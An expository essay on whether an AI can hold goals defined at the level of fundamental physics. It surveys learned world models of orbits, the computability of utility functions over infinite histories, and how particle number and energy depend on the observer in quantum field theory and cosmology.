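Arbital compares this with the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. Chimpanzees have brains organised much like ours, but their frontal cortexes are smaller and they have no recursive language. People could agree on all these facts and still disagree about how much to care about chimpanzees. Restating "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities would settle the question one way or the other, so it would be a moral decision as well as a scientific one.

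Whether carbon-14 counts as carbon would hardly affect the agent's plans for making diamond. Only about one carbon atom in a trillion in the air is carbon-14, so the agent could leave the question open and use the rest. Carbon-14 is also a poor material for this goal, because half of it turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. When an atom in the crystal decays, it stops counting as diamond, and so do up to four neighbours, because each is now bonded to one fewer carbon atom. An agent that wanted its diamonds to last for millions of years would therefore avoid carbon-14 even if it counted. Excluding carbon-13 would rule out more material, since it makes up about 1% of natural carbon.

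### What a model trained on orbits learned

The weighing example assumes that the agent's model contains atoms for the goal to refer to. But a learned model might predict well without containing the quantity that a goal is about. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied a similar possibility with planetary orbits. Kepler could predict orbits from the geometry of ellipses before Newton explained them with a law of gravity. The researchers tested whether a neural network that could predict orbits would also learn the law of gravity.

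They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. The model had 109 million parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. For each solar system, it received a sequence of 1,000 observations of the sun's and planets' positions and learned to predict the next position. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would mean no error.

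Vafa and colleagues then trained the network further on examples of gravitational force. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them, so a network that had organised its predictions around Newton's laws should have learned it easily. But the network predicted the force poorly. The researchers used a program to search for the formula that best matched the predictions on each of five samples of solar systems. The search returned a different formula for each sample, and none was close to Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When they gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search on its predictions recovered Newton's law all five times.

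Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in the board game Othello. Networks trained on lists of moves nearly always produced legal ones. When the researchers trained the networks further to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions were often wrong but still allowed the same legal next moves as the real board. The researchers suggest that a network trained to predict moves may keep only as much information about the board as it needs to predict them, which would be a macrostate in the terms used for gases.

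The orbit experiment tests only prediction. The transformer never chose an action, and its training gave it no preference about forces. But the result suggests that even an excellent predictor may have no ready-made variable that could be used to define a physics-level goal.

Two replies in 2026 dispute the extent of the failure. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment and argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that the further training damaged what the network had learned. They left the original network unchanged and looked for the force in its internal activity with a linear probe, which can only form weighted sums. On unfamiliar solar systems, the probe's output correlated at 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 for the network after further training. A formula fitted to the probe's output included the 1/r² term from Newton's law, along with other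 terms that don't belong in the law.

A high correlation doesn't prove that a network uses a quantity. Bao (2026), in *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, examined networks that predict video of a swinging pendulum. Even in untrained networks, Bao found functions of the internal state that correlated at up to 0.91 with the pendulum's energy. Bao allowed more complicated functions than a linear probe can form, so this doesn't refute Internò and colleagues. They also ran a control in which the same kind of probe, applied directly to the raw positions, reached only 0.45.

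*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network began training with no information about which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. They also varied how many past positions the network could use. With 100, it represented the shape of the ellipse very accurately. Reducing the number to two made its representation of the ellipse less accurate, but improved its representation of the force until it was almost perfect.

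The network that used 100 positions also predicted orbits better over long periods, because fitting an ellipse is less sensitive to noise. So in this experiment, the network that predicted better didn't learn the more fundamental physics. Liu and colleagues suspect that the force-based network would do better in unfamiliar situations, which might matter more to an agent that keeps changing its surroundings.

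A model can also represent a physical quantity but predict its future values incorrectly. After training, Bao's networks contained a quantity close to the pendulum's energy, which stayed nearly constant while they received real video. When they predicted further frames without new video, the quantity drifted. Correcting the drift reduced the prediction error by about 3% over 50 steps. An agent that planned with such a model could have the right concept of energy and still misjudge how much energy would remain after it carried out its plans.

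## A button that must be pressed once: goals over complete histories

The diamond maximizer's utility is a total over the whole history of the universe. If that history never ends, the total may be impossible to calculate, even with unlimited memory and perfect knowledge of physics. A program must answer after a finite number of steps, when it has examined only a finite part of the history, but some goals depend on all of it.

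Abram Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* describes an agent that gets 10 units of utility if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. Waiting one more day never lowers the agent's utility, but waiting forever leaves it with −10. Researchers call this the procrastination paradox. Although the goal can be stated in one sentence, no program can calculate the utility of every possible history.

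### Reductive utility

Demski uses the button to argue against reductive utility, a view with three tenets. The first is that possible worlds are physical configurations. This means that a list of basic facts, such as the positions and momenta of particles, describes each world completely, and that no fact on the list follows logically from the others. The second is that utility is a function of worlds. If so, someone who knew every physical fact would have nothing left to be unsure about, so any moral facts would have to follow from the physical ones. The third is that the function is computable.

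The button goal satisfies the first two tenets, which come close to the definition of a physics-level goal, and violates only the third, computability. The third tenet seems natural partly because it is unclear what it would mean for a computable agent to have uncomputable preferences. Demski rejects all three tenets, but he later conceded that he had combined separate points into a false dichotomy for the sake of illustration. Someone could keep the worlds and the utility function and give up only computability.

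### Why a computable utility function has to be continuous

A history can be written as an endless string of digits, with 1 for each day the agent presses the button and 0 for each day it doesn't. No program can calculate the utility of every such string to within one unit. Given the string of all zeros, whose utility is −10, such a program would have to print a number no higher than −9 and halt. By then it would have read only finitely many digits, say the first 5,000. Given a string of 5,000 zeros followed by a 1, it would read the same zeros and print the same number, but the correct answer is +10. The same argument applies however many digits the program reads before halting.

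A program can still get every history right except the string of all zeros. It searches for the first 1 and prints 10 when it finds one, so on all zeros it searches forever. Adding the agent's own source code to the description doesn't help in general, because deciding whether a program will ever press a button is a version of the halting problem. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it eventually stops.

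The same reasoning shows that any computable utility function must be continuous, meaning that a long enough opening stretch of a history determines its utility to any desired precision. In *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) state the condition this way: for every permitted error ε there is a number of steps H such that any two histories that agree for the first H steps differ in value by at most ε. Suppose a press is worth half a unit on the first day, a quarter on the second, an eighth on the third and so on. The first ten days then determine the total to within 1/1,024. A deadline also makes a goal continuous. "Press the button within 1,000 days" is computable, and so is the earlier goal of having many live cells at step T in the Game of Life.

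If every history had the same finite length and a finite number of possible states at each step, every utility function would be computable, because a lookup table could list the utility of each history. The table would be far too large for any agent to store. Computability is therefore an extra obstacle only for goals about an endless future or infinite space, and nobody knows whether the universe has either. People do have such goals, though. "Humanity never dies out" has the same structure as the button goal with success and failure swapped, since a program could detect an extinction but could never confirm that none will come.

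Yang and colleagues prove that if a goal is continuous, some algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy by trial and error with high probability, after a number of trials that depends only on quantities the agent knows in advance. If the goal is computable, the same holds for the number of computing steps. They had earlier proved that this fails for goals in linear temporal logic, a formal language with words such as "always" and "eventually", when there is no deadline.

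An example with two rooms shows why it can be hard to learn how to make something happen "eventually". In one room, a bell has a 1 in N chance of ringing each day. In the other, it never rings. The agent can practise in both but must then choose one to stay in permanently. If it wants the bell to ring at some time, the first room makes success certain and the second makes it impossible, however large N is. Telling the rooms apart takes roughly N days of practice, so if the agent doesn't know N, no amount of practice set in advance is sure to be enough. For an agent that discounts the future, choosing the wrong room matters less as N grows, because the bell would probably ring so late that it would be worth almost nothing to the agent.

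A further problem with the diamond goal is that diamond lasting forever adds utility without limit. De Blanc (2009) proved in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* that an unbounded utility function leaves the expected utility of every policy undefined if the agent's beliefs cover all computable hypotheses and meet some further conditions. He admits that one of these conditions may not be very plausible. The St. Petersburg game shows how an expected value can be infinite. A player tosses a coin until it lands tails, and wins 2 units if this happens on the first toss, 4 if it happens on the second, 8 on the third and so on. Each possibility adds 1 unit to the expected value (½ × 2, ¼ × 4 and so on), so the total is infinite. The problem is worse with AIXI's weights, because an n-bit program gets a weight of 2^−n but some short programs describe payoffs far larger than 2ⁿ. De Blanc's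 agent values sequences of its own perceptions, but a diamond maximizer with similar beliefs would probably also need a bound or a discount before it could compare any two plans.

### Updating the chance of an eventual press

An agent can pursue the button goal without ever calculating the utility of a complete history. It needs a probability that it will eventually press the button, and a rule for revising that probability as the days pass. Suppose that it starts with a probability of 2^−(t+2) for a first press on day t, counting from day 0. These add up to ¼ + ⅛ + … = ½, and the other ½ is the probability that it never presses. After n days without a press, the remaining possibilities for a press have a total weight of 2^−(n+1), so the chance of an eventual press is

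2^−(n+1) / (2^−(n+1) + ½) = 1 / (1 + 2ⁿ).

If this chance is p, the expected utility is 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10. It starts at 0 and falls to −3.3, −6 and −7.8 after one, two and three idle days. These figures are consistent with one another. On day 0, the agent has a ¼ chance of pressing at once, worth 10, and a ¾ chance of starting day 1 with an expected utility of −3⅓. The weighted average is ¼ × 10 − ¾ × 3⅓ = 0, the expected utility on day 0.

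Such an agent would press the button immediately, since pressing is worth 10 and waiting is worth less. Demski uses this kind of calculation only to show that an agent can coherently update preferences that no computable utility function represents. The calculation doesn't resolve the paradox's original logical puzzle of how an agent should predict its own future choices.

### Preferences about events

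Jeffrey and Bolker's decision theory allows for this by assigning values to events instead of complete worlds. Three well-known theorems connect rational preference to expected utility, and *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) distinguishes them by what the agent ranks. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, the agent ranks lotteries. In Savage's, it ranks acts, and in Bolker's, it ranks propositions, such as "the agent presses the button this week".

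In ordinary probability theory a proposition, or event, is a set of worlds, and "and", "or" and "not" act on these sets. Jeffrey and Bolker take events and these operations as basic and don't require any worlds. A complete world would be an event so specific that nothing could be added to it, and their axioms assume that there are none. The event "the agent presses the button on day 3" divides into pressing with the left hand and pressing with the right, and each of those divides further, without end.

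The agent's judgments about broad events don't rest on judgments about narrower ones. Tables and quarks also have equal standing, because the agent infers both from experience. Judging events directly is much closer to what an embedded agent can do, since it never has a complete microstate to evaluate. Demski finds it hard to believe that humans have even an approximate utility function, but easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions.

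The agent can observe whether it pressed the button today, but not whether it is in a world where the button is pressed at some time or one where it is never pressed. A physical description of the universe's history also goes moment by moment, and no single microstate in it specifies that the button is never pressed. The utility function would be trivial to compute if there were only those two worlds, so one might object that the paradox comes from a bad choice of description, but neither the agent's observations nor the physical description directly identifies which of the two worlds is the actual one.

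### Savage's small worlds

Leonard Savage faced an older form of this problem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He proved that anyone whose choices satisfy seven axioms acts as if maximising expected utility. *A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* (2017) describes his theory as one in which the agent considers all possible states of the world, and its decision has no effect on which state is true. Taken literally, this would require people to make only one decision in their lives, choosing a policy that covers every contingency. Savage associated this ideal with the proverb "look before you leap", and thought that nobody could follow it fully even when planning a picnic.

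People leave decisions until they need to make them, so Savage distinguished the grand world, which includes every detail, from small worlds, in which each state stands for many grand-world states. For someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, the small world may have two states, rain and no rain. Each is a macrostate in the sense used for gases. An outcome such as "dry, but carrying an umbrella" looks final in the small world, but its value depends on what happens afterwards, so in the grand world it is another gamble.

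Savage knew it was a weakness of his theory that a small world can satisfy all seven axioms and still give different probabilities from the grand world. He had no practical test for when this happens. He thought people were unlikely to be misled by it, but he kept the grand world as the standard that small worlds should match. Jeffrey and Bolker's theory doesn't need that standard. It also drops Savage's assumption that decisions leave the state of the world unchanged. That assumption can't hold if the state is a complete physical history, because an embedded agent's decisions are part of that history.

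### Betting on one's own future behaviour

Jeffrey and Bolker's axioms require an agent's values to be coherent, but checking this may take more reasoning than a bounded agent can do. Demski therefore prefers a version based on logical induction, which Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues developed in *Logical Induction* (2016) to handle uncertainty about mathematics. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow such uncertainty. If a claim about the 87,653rd digit of π is true, it follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, so an ideal reasoner would have to be equally sure of both. But a person who hasn't calculated the digit can reasonably give each possible digit a probability of 10%.

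Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as market prices. A share in a sentence pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents corresponds to a probability of 50%. A slow process proves theorems one after another. The prices meet the researchers' criterion if no trading strategy that runs reasonably fast on a computer could make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues describe an algorithm that meets the criterion and prove that its prices reflect many patterns long before the relevant theorems are proved. For instance, if late digits of π are hard to predict, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents for large n.

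On Demski's proposal, the agent would have a price for "I will eventually press the button" but no utility function. It would keep an estimate of its utility and revise the estimate in any way that other traders couldn't easily exploit. Logical induction can handle sentences that nobody will ever prove. According to *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024), bets in a simple market that paid out on proofs would only be bets on whether a sentence is provable. Logical induction also takes into account which combinations of truth values are consistent with what has been proved so far, so an unprovable sentence can keep a price above zero.

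*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that a logical inductor learns to recognise many programs that halt and many that provably don't. But if a program runs forever and no proof of this exists, the probability the inductor assigns to its halting stays above zero even in the limit. If an agent with the button goal made its decision to press depend on such a program, it could keep assigning some probability to an eventual press that never came.

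In the simple version of the goal, this does no harm, because the agent presses as soon as it has any doubt. Demski accepts that an agent based on logical induction could procrastinate forever when waiting has a real benefit. Suppose that pressing on day t is worth 2ᵗ units and never pressing is worth nothing. An agent that is 60% confident it will press on some later day values waiting at at least 0.6 × 2^(t+1) = 1.2 × 2ᵗ, so it waits. If it stays that confident, it never presses and gets nothing.

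This example relies on an unbounded prize. If pressing on day t were worth only 1 − 1/t, an agent with a steady 1% doubt about its future self would press by about day 100, when the most it could still gain by waiting no longer outweighed the risk. It could wait forever only if its doubt shrank about as fast as the possible gain. Demski regards the mistaken confidence as coherent and the failure as a possible alignment problem, since the system's builders might object strongly to its behaviour. Logical induction is far from a practical method. Garrabrant and colleagues say their algorithm uses resources inefficiently, doesn't make decisions, and has guarantees that mostly hold only in the long run.

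### A button controlled by a random program

The reviewer who wanted a precise language for events also doubts that expectations are any easier to compute than utilities. In the counterexample, coin tosses at the beginning of time set the bits of a computer program, one toss for each bit. The button goes down on day n if the program halts after exactly n steps. An agent can calculate the probability of anything that happens by a given day by running the possible programs for that many steps.

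The probability that the button ever goes down is the probability that a random program halts, known as Chaitin's constant, or Ω. No algorithm can calculate Ω to every requested accuracy. If an agent knew the first n binary digits of Ω, it could run all programs side by side until the total probability of those that had halted reached the value given by those digits. No other program of up to n bits could then halt, because it would push the total above Ω. The agent would therefore know which programs of up to n bits halt, and no algorithm can determine this for every n.

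The expected utility of leaving the button to the program is 20Ω − 10, so it is uncomputable too. The agent can still establish a lower limit. If the programs that have halted so far account for a probability of 0.3, the expected utility is at least 20 × 0.3 − 10 = −4. Some decisions don't require knowing Ω. If the agent could press the button itself, it would, since pressing is worth 10 and Ω is less than 1. But if it were instead offered a fixed payment to disconnect the button, the button would never go down and the agent would end up with the payment minus 10. To decide whether to accept, it would have to know whether 20Ω was larger than the payment. If 20Ω is larger, running programs will eventually show this, but no method gives the right answer for every possible payment.

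The trouble disappears if the goal is continuous, as it is when the button must be pressed within 1,000 days. The agent then needs only the probability that a random program halts within 1,000 steps, which it can calculate in principle. This supports the reviewer's suspicion that uncomputable utility functions aren't worth the effort, at least until researchers understand the computable ones better. The reviewer also cites infra-Bayesian physicalism as evidence that solving the ontology problem doesn't require giving up utility functions. That theory keeps them but changes how agents take expectations. But a deadline changes the goal, because an agent that could press the button only on day 1,001 would have no reason to press it.

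### From computable preferences to a computable utility function

A defender of the third tenet might say that agents have computable preferences, and that a computable utility function follows from them. Lopez-Wild proves a result of this kind in *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that if an agent's preferences between gambles satisfy certain axioms, some utility function represents them. Their theorem gives no general method for finding that function when there are infinitely many outcomes.

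Lopez-Wild adds one condition about simple gambles, which have finitely many outcomes, taken from a standard list, and fractions as probabilities. For each simple gamble, one program must be able to list everything the agent strictly prefers to it, and another must list everything the agent likes strictly less. The programs list small ranges of gambles because there are too many gambles to name individually. If the agent's preferences are also continuous, a computable utility function exists, and an observer with access to the preferences can calculate it.

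Lopez-Wild's method estimates an outcome's utility by comparing the outcome with gambles. Suppose that an agent prefers a tonne of diamond to none, and we assign these outcomes utilities of 1 and 0. To find the utility of half a tonne, we compare it with gambles that yield a tonne with probability q and otherwise nothing. If the agent strictly prefers half a tonne to the gamble with q = 0.62, but strictly prefers the gamble with q = 0.63 to half a tonne, then the utility of half a tonne lies between 0.62 and 0.63. Further comparisons narrow the range. The method uses only strict preferences, which a program can confirm. The classical proof relies on the value of q at which the agent is exactly indifferent, but doesn't give a way to calculate it.

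The button goal still fails under the theorem. Consider the histories in which the agent presses the button only once, on day 1, day 2, day 3 and so on. The later the press, the longer the history matches the all-zero history, in which the agent never presses the button. Yet all the histories with a press are equally good, and the all-zero history is much worse. Preferences that jump like this aren't continuous, so they fail Lopez-Wild's condition. A limit on what agents can compute therefore excludes the button goal whether it applies to utilities or to preferences, as long as the agent has to rank complete histories. The theorem doesn't apply to Demski's agent because that agent ranks only events.

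The result also matters for the descriptive sense of having a goal, since it specifies when an observer can calculate a utility function from an agent's preferences. But the observer needs to know those preferences over a vast range of gambles with known odds, and *Formalising the intentional stance 1* points out that in practice the observer may have only the system's behaviour. Lopez-Wild proves a converse theorem for a restricted class of outcome spaces, and leaves open whether Savage's theorem, which derives probabilities as well as utilities, has a computable version.

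### AIXI with a goal other than reward

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, replace AIXI's reward with any continuous utility function over its history of actions and observations, and prove that an optimal policy then always exists. Without continuity, there may be no optimal policy, as they show with another button. First pressing it at step t gives a utility of 1 − 1/t, so pressing at step 10 gives 0.9 and pressing at step 100 gives 0.99. Pressing one step later always gives more, and never pressing gives 0, so no policy is optimal. The utility function for Demski's button is also discontinuous, but pressing that button at any time is optimal, so continuity isn't necessary for an optimal policy to exist.

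Goals over complete histories also have to cover histories that stop. Some of the programs in AIXI's mixture predict a few observations and then nothing more, and no algorithm can identify and remove all of them. The end of the predictions can be interpreted as the agent's death. The agent's designers must then assign a utility to each unfinished history, such as three idle days followed by nothing. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that the missing predictions can instead be treated as ignorance about what comes next. They examine a rule under which the agent assumes the worst possible continuation, which for three idle days would be that nobody ever presses the button.

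The choice between these interpretations can reverse a decision. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's environments, an agent can repeatedly choose between a safe action that gives a reward of 1 and a risky action that has a ½ chance of ending the interaction and otherwise gives a reward of 2. The reward at step t is multiplied by 2^−t. Always playing safe is worth 1. If the end means death, always taking the risk is worth ⅔. If it means ignorance, and the worst possible reward is 1 per step, each missing step counts as a reward of 1 and always taking the risk is worth 4/3.

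Even a continuous utility function doesn't make AIXI's expected utilities computable, because AIXI's beliefs are uncomputable. Wyeth and Hutter show that under the pessimistic rule, a program can approximate the expected utility from below if it can approximate the utility function from below. As with Ω, the program can't compute how close its estimate is. Wyeth and Hutter's agents value only histories of their own actions and observations. To give such an agent a goal about microstates, its designers would still have to locate the microstates inside the programs it uses to make predictions, as they would for a diamond maximizer.

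## Maximising energy or particle number when physics revises its own terms

Even if designers could find physical quantities inside an agent's world model, they would still have to choose one that stays meaningful as physics improves. Tegmark expects energy and the arrangement of particles to do so, but the history of physics gives some reason for doubt. In 1789 the chemist Antoine Lavoisier listed caloric, a weightless fluid that supposedly carried heat, among the chemical elements. According to the best science of the time, an agent that maximised caloric would have had a goal about a physical quantity, but caloric doesn't exist. The agent could have restated its goal in terms of thermal energy or entropy, but these don't always favour the same actions. For example, letting a hot brick warm a cold one raises their total entropy but leaves their total thermal energy the same.

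Energy and particles are much better established than caloric was, and later theories have kept both. But quantum field theory and general relativity allow particles to be counted and energy to be added up only under certain conditions.

### Counting particles

A guitar string can vibrate in many patterns, called modes, each with its own frequency. A quantum field has modes too, but each mode can have only certain, evenly spaced energies. A mode three steps above its lowest energy contains three particles. When every mode is at its lowest energy, there are no particles, and the field is in its vacuum state. *There are no particles, there are only fields* (2012) quotes Michael Redhead's view that particle states are an idealization that nobody ever observes, and that quantum field theory is really about fields and their local excitations.

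The number of particles therefore depends on how one divides the field into modes. *The Unruh effect and its applications* (Crispino, Higuchi and Matsas, 2007) explains that the usual division sorts vibrations by frequency, which depends on the observer's measure of time. Observers moving at different constant velocities agree on which state is the vacuum. A steadily accelerating observer disagrees with them, because a vibration that has a single frequency by an unaccelerated observer's clock is a mixture of many frequencies by the accelerating observer's clock.

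Some of the mixture has negative frequency, which means that it oscillates in the opposite sense. If β_Ii measures how much of this kind links the inertial observer's mode i to the accelerating observer's mode I, then in the inertial observer's vacuum the accelerating observer's mode I contains on average

N_I = the sum over all i of |β_Ii|²

particles. For two inertial observers, every β is zero. For the accelerating observer they aren't, and the particles have the same distribution of energies as a warm bath at temperature

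T = ħa / (2πkc),

where a is the acceleration and c is the speed of light. This is the Unruh effect, which the physicist William Unruh described in 1976. At the acceleration of a falling apple, the temperature is only about 4 × 10⁻²⁰ kelvin. Reaching one kelvin would take an acceleration 25 billion billion times greater.

Neither observer is mistaken. If a particle detector accelerates through the vacuum, it clicks, and *A Manifestly Causal Approach to Quantum Field Theory* (2025) notes that both observers calculate the same rate of clicks. They differ only in their explanations: the accelerating observer sees the detector absorb particles from the bath, while the inertial observer sees it emit a particle with each click, using energy from whatever is pushing it. Crispino and colleagues also discuss protons, which can turn into neutrons under extreme acceleration. To an inertial observer,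 the proton emits other particles as it changes, but to an observer accelerating with it, the proton may absorb an electron from the bath.

Some physicists have questioned whether the effect exists. Crispino and colleagues reply that it follows from the definitions of quantum field theory and needs no more experimental confirmation than the theory of free fields does.

An agent that wanted as many particles as possible would have to know which observer's count mattered. If its own count mattered, it could detect more particles by accelerating, though the gain would be tiny at any acceleration it could survive. Gravity makes the problem worse, because in a curved spacetime with no symmetry in time there are infinitely many ways to divide the field into modes and no reason to prefer one. Crispino and colleagues conclude that there is no reason to expect a useful concept of particles in such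 a spacetime.

Designers could repair the goal by counting the clicks of a fixed set of detectors on fixed paths, since all observers agree about clicks. But the goal would then be about detectors, and the agent might do best by shining a torch at them. Designers could instead use the count made by observers at rest relative to the cosmic microwave background. They would also need to set a minimum energy per particle, because otherwise the agent would turn everything it could into radio waves of ever longer wavelength. One joule can make about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ photons of green light or 1.5 × 10²⁷ photons of radio waves at one megahertz.

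A third repair is to count baryons, the family of particles that includes protons and neutrons, and subtract antibaryons. The accelerating observer's bath contains particles and antiparticles in equal numbers, so it adds nothing to this total. However, physicists have never observed a change in the total, so an agent with this goal would have a well-defined quantity to maximise but no known way to increase it.

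### Adding up energy

Energy has a similar problem even without general relativity. The total energy of an isolated system never changes. An agent inside one could move energy or change its form but not create more, so every action would be equally good for maximising total energy.

The mathematician Emmy Noether proved in 1918 that conservation of energy depends on a symmetry in time, meaning that the laws of physics and the background in which things happen must stay the same. In general relativity, space and time can themselves change. They do so in an expanding universe, so Noether's theorem no longer provides a fixed total energy.

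The microwave background shows what happens instead. Its light has travelled since about 380,000 years after the big bang, and the expansion of space has stretched its wavelength about 1,100 times. A photon's energy is inversely proportional to its wavelength, so each photon has lost more than 99.9% of its energy, and no other object has gained it. For a region of volume V that expands along with the universe, with energy density ρ and pressure p, the rule is

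change in ρV = −p × change in V.

Ordinary matter has almost no pressure, so its energy in the region stays the same. Radiation has a pressure of ρ/3, and its energy halves when the universe doubles in width. Dark energy, if its density is constant, has a pressure of −ρ, and its energy grows eightfold. The same equation describes a gas that loses energy by pushing a piston, but the universe has no piston to receive the energy.

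If the missing energy is in gravity, observers will not agree on how much of it is at any given point. A person in free fall feels no gravity, so a suitable choice of observer makes the gravitational field vanish at that point, along with any energy assigned to it there. Physicists can define the total energy of an isolated star by measuring its gravity from far away, where space is nearly flat, but a universe with galaxies everywhere has no such outside region. Some physicists still give gravity a negative energy so that total energy is conserved. For a universe that closes on itself, the total is then always zero, which again leaves an agent nothing to maximise.

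A repaired goal could be to maximise the total energy of matter and radiation in one expanding region on a chosen date, as measured by observers at rest relative to the microwave background. This would give the agent a reason to put out the stars. A star that turns hydrogen into helium converts about 0.7% of the hydrogen's mass into other forms of energy, mostly light. The light then loses energy as the universe expands, while unburnt hydrogen doesn't. An agent that still relied on the older conservation law would expect the total to be the same whether or not the stars burned.

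Designers could also ask for energy in a particular place and form, such as the energy stored in a bank of batteries. Gravity in a laboratory is too weak to make that energy hard to define, but few people would call this a goal about fundamental physics.

No experiment could show which repair was correct, because the repairs define different goals that looked the same in the older theory. Defining energy and particle number also requires choices, just as defining entropy requires a choice of coarse-graining. Tegmark's guarantee therefore holds only if someone has made those choices in advance, for a theory that physicists may not have discovered yet.

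### Is there a lowest level?

If these problems come from incomplete physics, an agent might avoid them by waiting until it has found the lowest level and stating its goal in the terms used there. This plan assumes that a lowest level exists. *Is There a Fundamental Level?*, a 2003 article by the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer, argues that the evidence gives us no good reason to believe in one. Scientists have found molecules, then atoms, then nuclei, then quarks, and nothing in this record shows that the series has to end. Schaffer also argues that if there is no lowest level, people and molecules are just as real as electrons.

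The record is too short to show that the series goes on forever, either. Even if a world contained endlessly smaller parts, one level could still determine everything else, and a goal could reasonably be defined at that level.

*Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism* (2024) questions the further assumption that facts about large things always depend on facts about small ones. People formed this assumption from familiar objects, such as cloth made of threads, and it held down to atoms and below. But physicists now theorise about the Planck length, about 10²⁵ times smaller than an atom. Quantum mechanics has already shown that everyday intuitions can fail at small scales, so the most basic description of the world may not be about its smallest parts.

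A finite agent would have difficulty knowing that it had found the most fundamental level of physics. Studying shorter distances takes higher energies, and an experiment with limited energy can't rule out structure too small for it to detect. Near the Planck length, the required energy should create a black hole that hides any finer detail. That might limit what anyone can test, but it wouldn't show that nothing smaller exists. An agent might still become fairly confident, for instance if it found a simple theory that explained every observation and had no adjustable constants. If it became completely certain and was wrong, it couldn't accept evidence of a deeper level, like the diamond maximizer that could believe only in atoms.

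If physics has no lowest level, the universe has no complete microstate, only a microstate relative to each theory. A utility function over complete microstates would then have no input. Jeffrey and Bolker's decision theory avoids this problem because it doesn't require complete worlds.

### One system with two descriptions

Even a final theory might not provide a single set of basic terms. In 1997 the physicist Juan Maldacena proposed that a certain kind of universe with gravity is exactly equivalent to a system without gravity that has one fewer dimension. This is the AdS/CFT correspondence, the best-studied example of holographic duality.

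A tin of soup gives a rough picture. One theory describes the inside of the tin, or the bulk, which contains gravity and perhaps black holes. Another describes quantum fields that exist only on the surface, or the boundary. A "dictionary" translates each state and each operation from one theory into the other. For example, the dictionary relates how strongly a patch of the boundary is entangled with the rest to the area of a certain surface inside the bulk. (Entanglement is a link between quantum systems that makes it impossible to describe them fully one at a time.)

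The correspondence is a conjecture, and it applies to anti-de Sitter space, whose geometry behaves like a box with walls. Our universe has no such walls, and its expansion is speeding up. But if the conjecture is right, an agent in an anti-de Sitter universe couldn't settle on one lowest level by learning more physics, because the two descriptions would be equally accurate, even though they give space different numbers of dimensions. A goal of filling space with something would have an exact counterpart on the boundary, but that counterpart might not look like a goal about filling space.

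### The cost of translation

Translating such a goal could take far too much computation. The best-known argument concerns eternal black holes, solutions of Einstein's equations in which a wormhole connects two regions. The wormhole's volume keeps growing for a time that increases exponentially with the black hole's entropy, whereas quantities that are easy to measure on the boundary soon settle to steady values. The physicist Leonard Susskind proposed that the volume corresponds to circuit complexity, the smallest number of elementary operations a quantum computer would need to produce the boundary state from a standard starting state.

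*Computational pseudorandomness, the wormhole growth paradox, and constraints on the AdS/CFT duality* (Bouland, Fefferman and Vazirani, 2019) argues that whatever the volume corresponds to must be extremely hard to determine from the boundary. The paper models the boundary as n qubits. In each of ℓ rounds, the system evolves until any disturbance has spread through all of it, and then an operation chosen at random from four, including doing nothing, acts on one qubit. Forty rounds therefore have 4⁴⁰, or about 10²⁴, possible sequences of operations.

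Anyone who knows the sequence can run the evolution backwards and work out how long it lasted. To anyone without the sequence, the state looks random, and the time needed to find out how long the evolution lasted grows exponentially with ℓ. The operations hardly change the size of the wormhole.

One group of these states has wormhole volumes of about n², and another has volumes of about n³. If n is 1,000, the second group's wormholes are about a thousand times larger. Yet no efficient measurement on the boundary can determine which group a state belongs to. In the bulk, the difference is easy to find. One could place a chain of observers along the wormhole and have each try to signal the next before hitting the singularity. The number of successful signals gives a rough estimate of the volume.

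Let T(n) be the time it takes to distinguish the two groups on the boundary, and t(n) the time it takes in the bulk. Translating a state from the boundary to the bulk must then cost at least about

T(n) / t(n).

Otherwise one could translate the boundary state, simulate the observers and get the answer in less time than T(n). Since T(n) grows exponentially and t(n) doesn't, the time needed for translation grows exponentially too.

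This conclusion assumes that a quantum computer could simulate the bulk efficiently. That would follow from the quantum extended Church-Turing thesis, the claim that a quantum computer can efficiently do any calculation that a physical system can do efficiently. Bouland and colleagues therefore conclude that either the dictionary is exponentially complex or the thesis fails for quantum gravity.

Bouland and colleagues prove that the states are hard to tell apart only in a toy model, where the evolution randomly shuffles strings of bits. They sketch a proof for a random quantum evolution and conjecture that the same holds for real black holes. Careful energy measurements on enough copies of a state might reveal the hidden operations, though Bouland and colleagues expect this to take more copies than estimating the volume does. Observers inside the wormhole couldn't measure its volume, because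 they couldn't meet to compare results. The argument works only because a computer could simulate them all and combine what they saw.

Susskind (2020), in *Horizons Protect Church-Turing*, replies with an example that needs only one observer. Alice jumps into a black hole and quickly discovers whether its complexity is growing abnormally slowly, which should take exponentially long to determine from the boundary. Aaronson's *On black holes, holography, the Quantum Extended Church-Turing Thesis, fully homomorphic encryption* describes such an observer learning the answer in the last seconds before the black hole destroys her. Susskind would limit the thesis to observers who can still communicate with the boundary. He accepts that the dictionary is highly complex, and thinks attempts to describe the black hole's interior explicitly in boundary terms will probably fail because they would need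 exponential resources.

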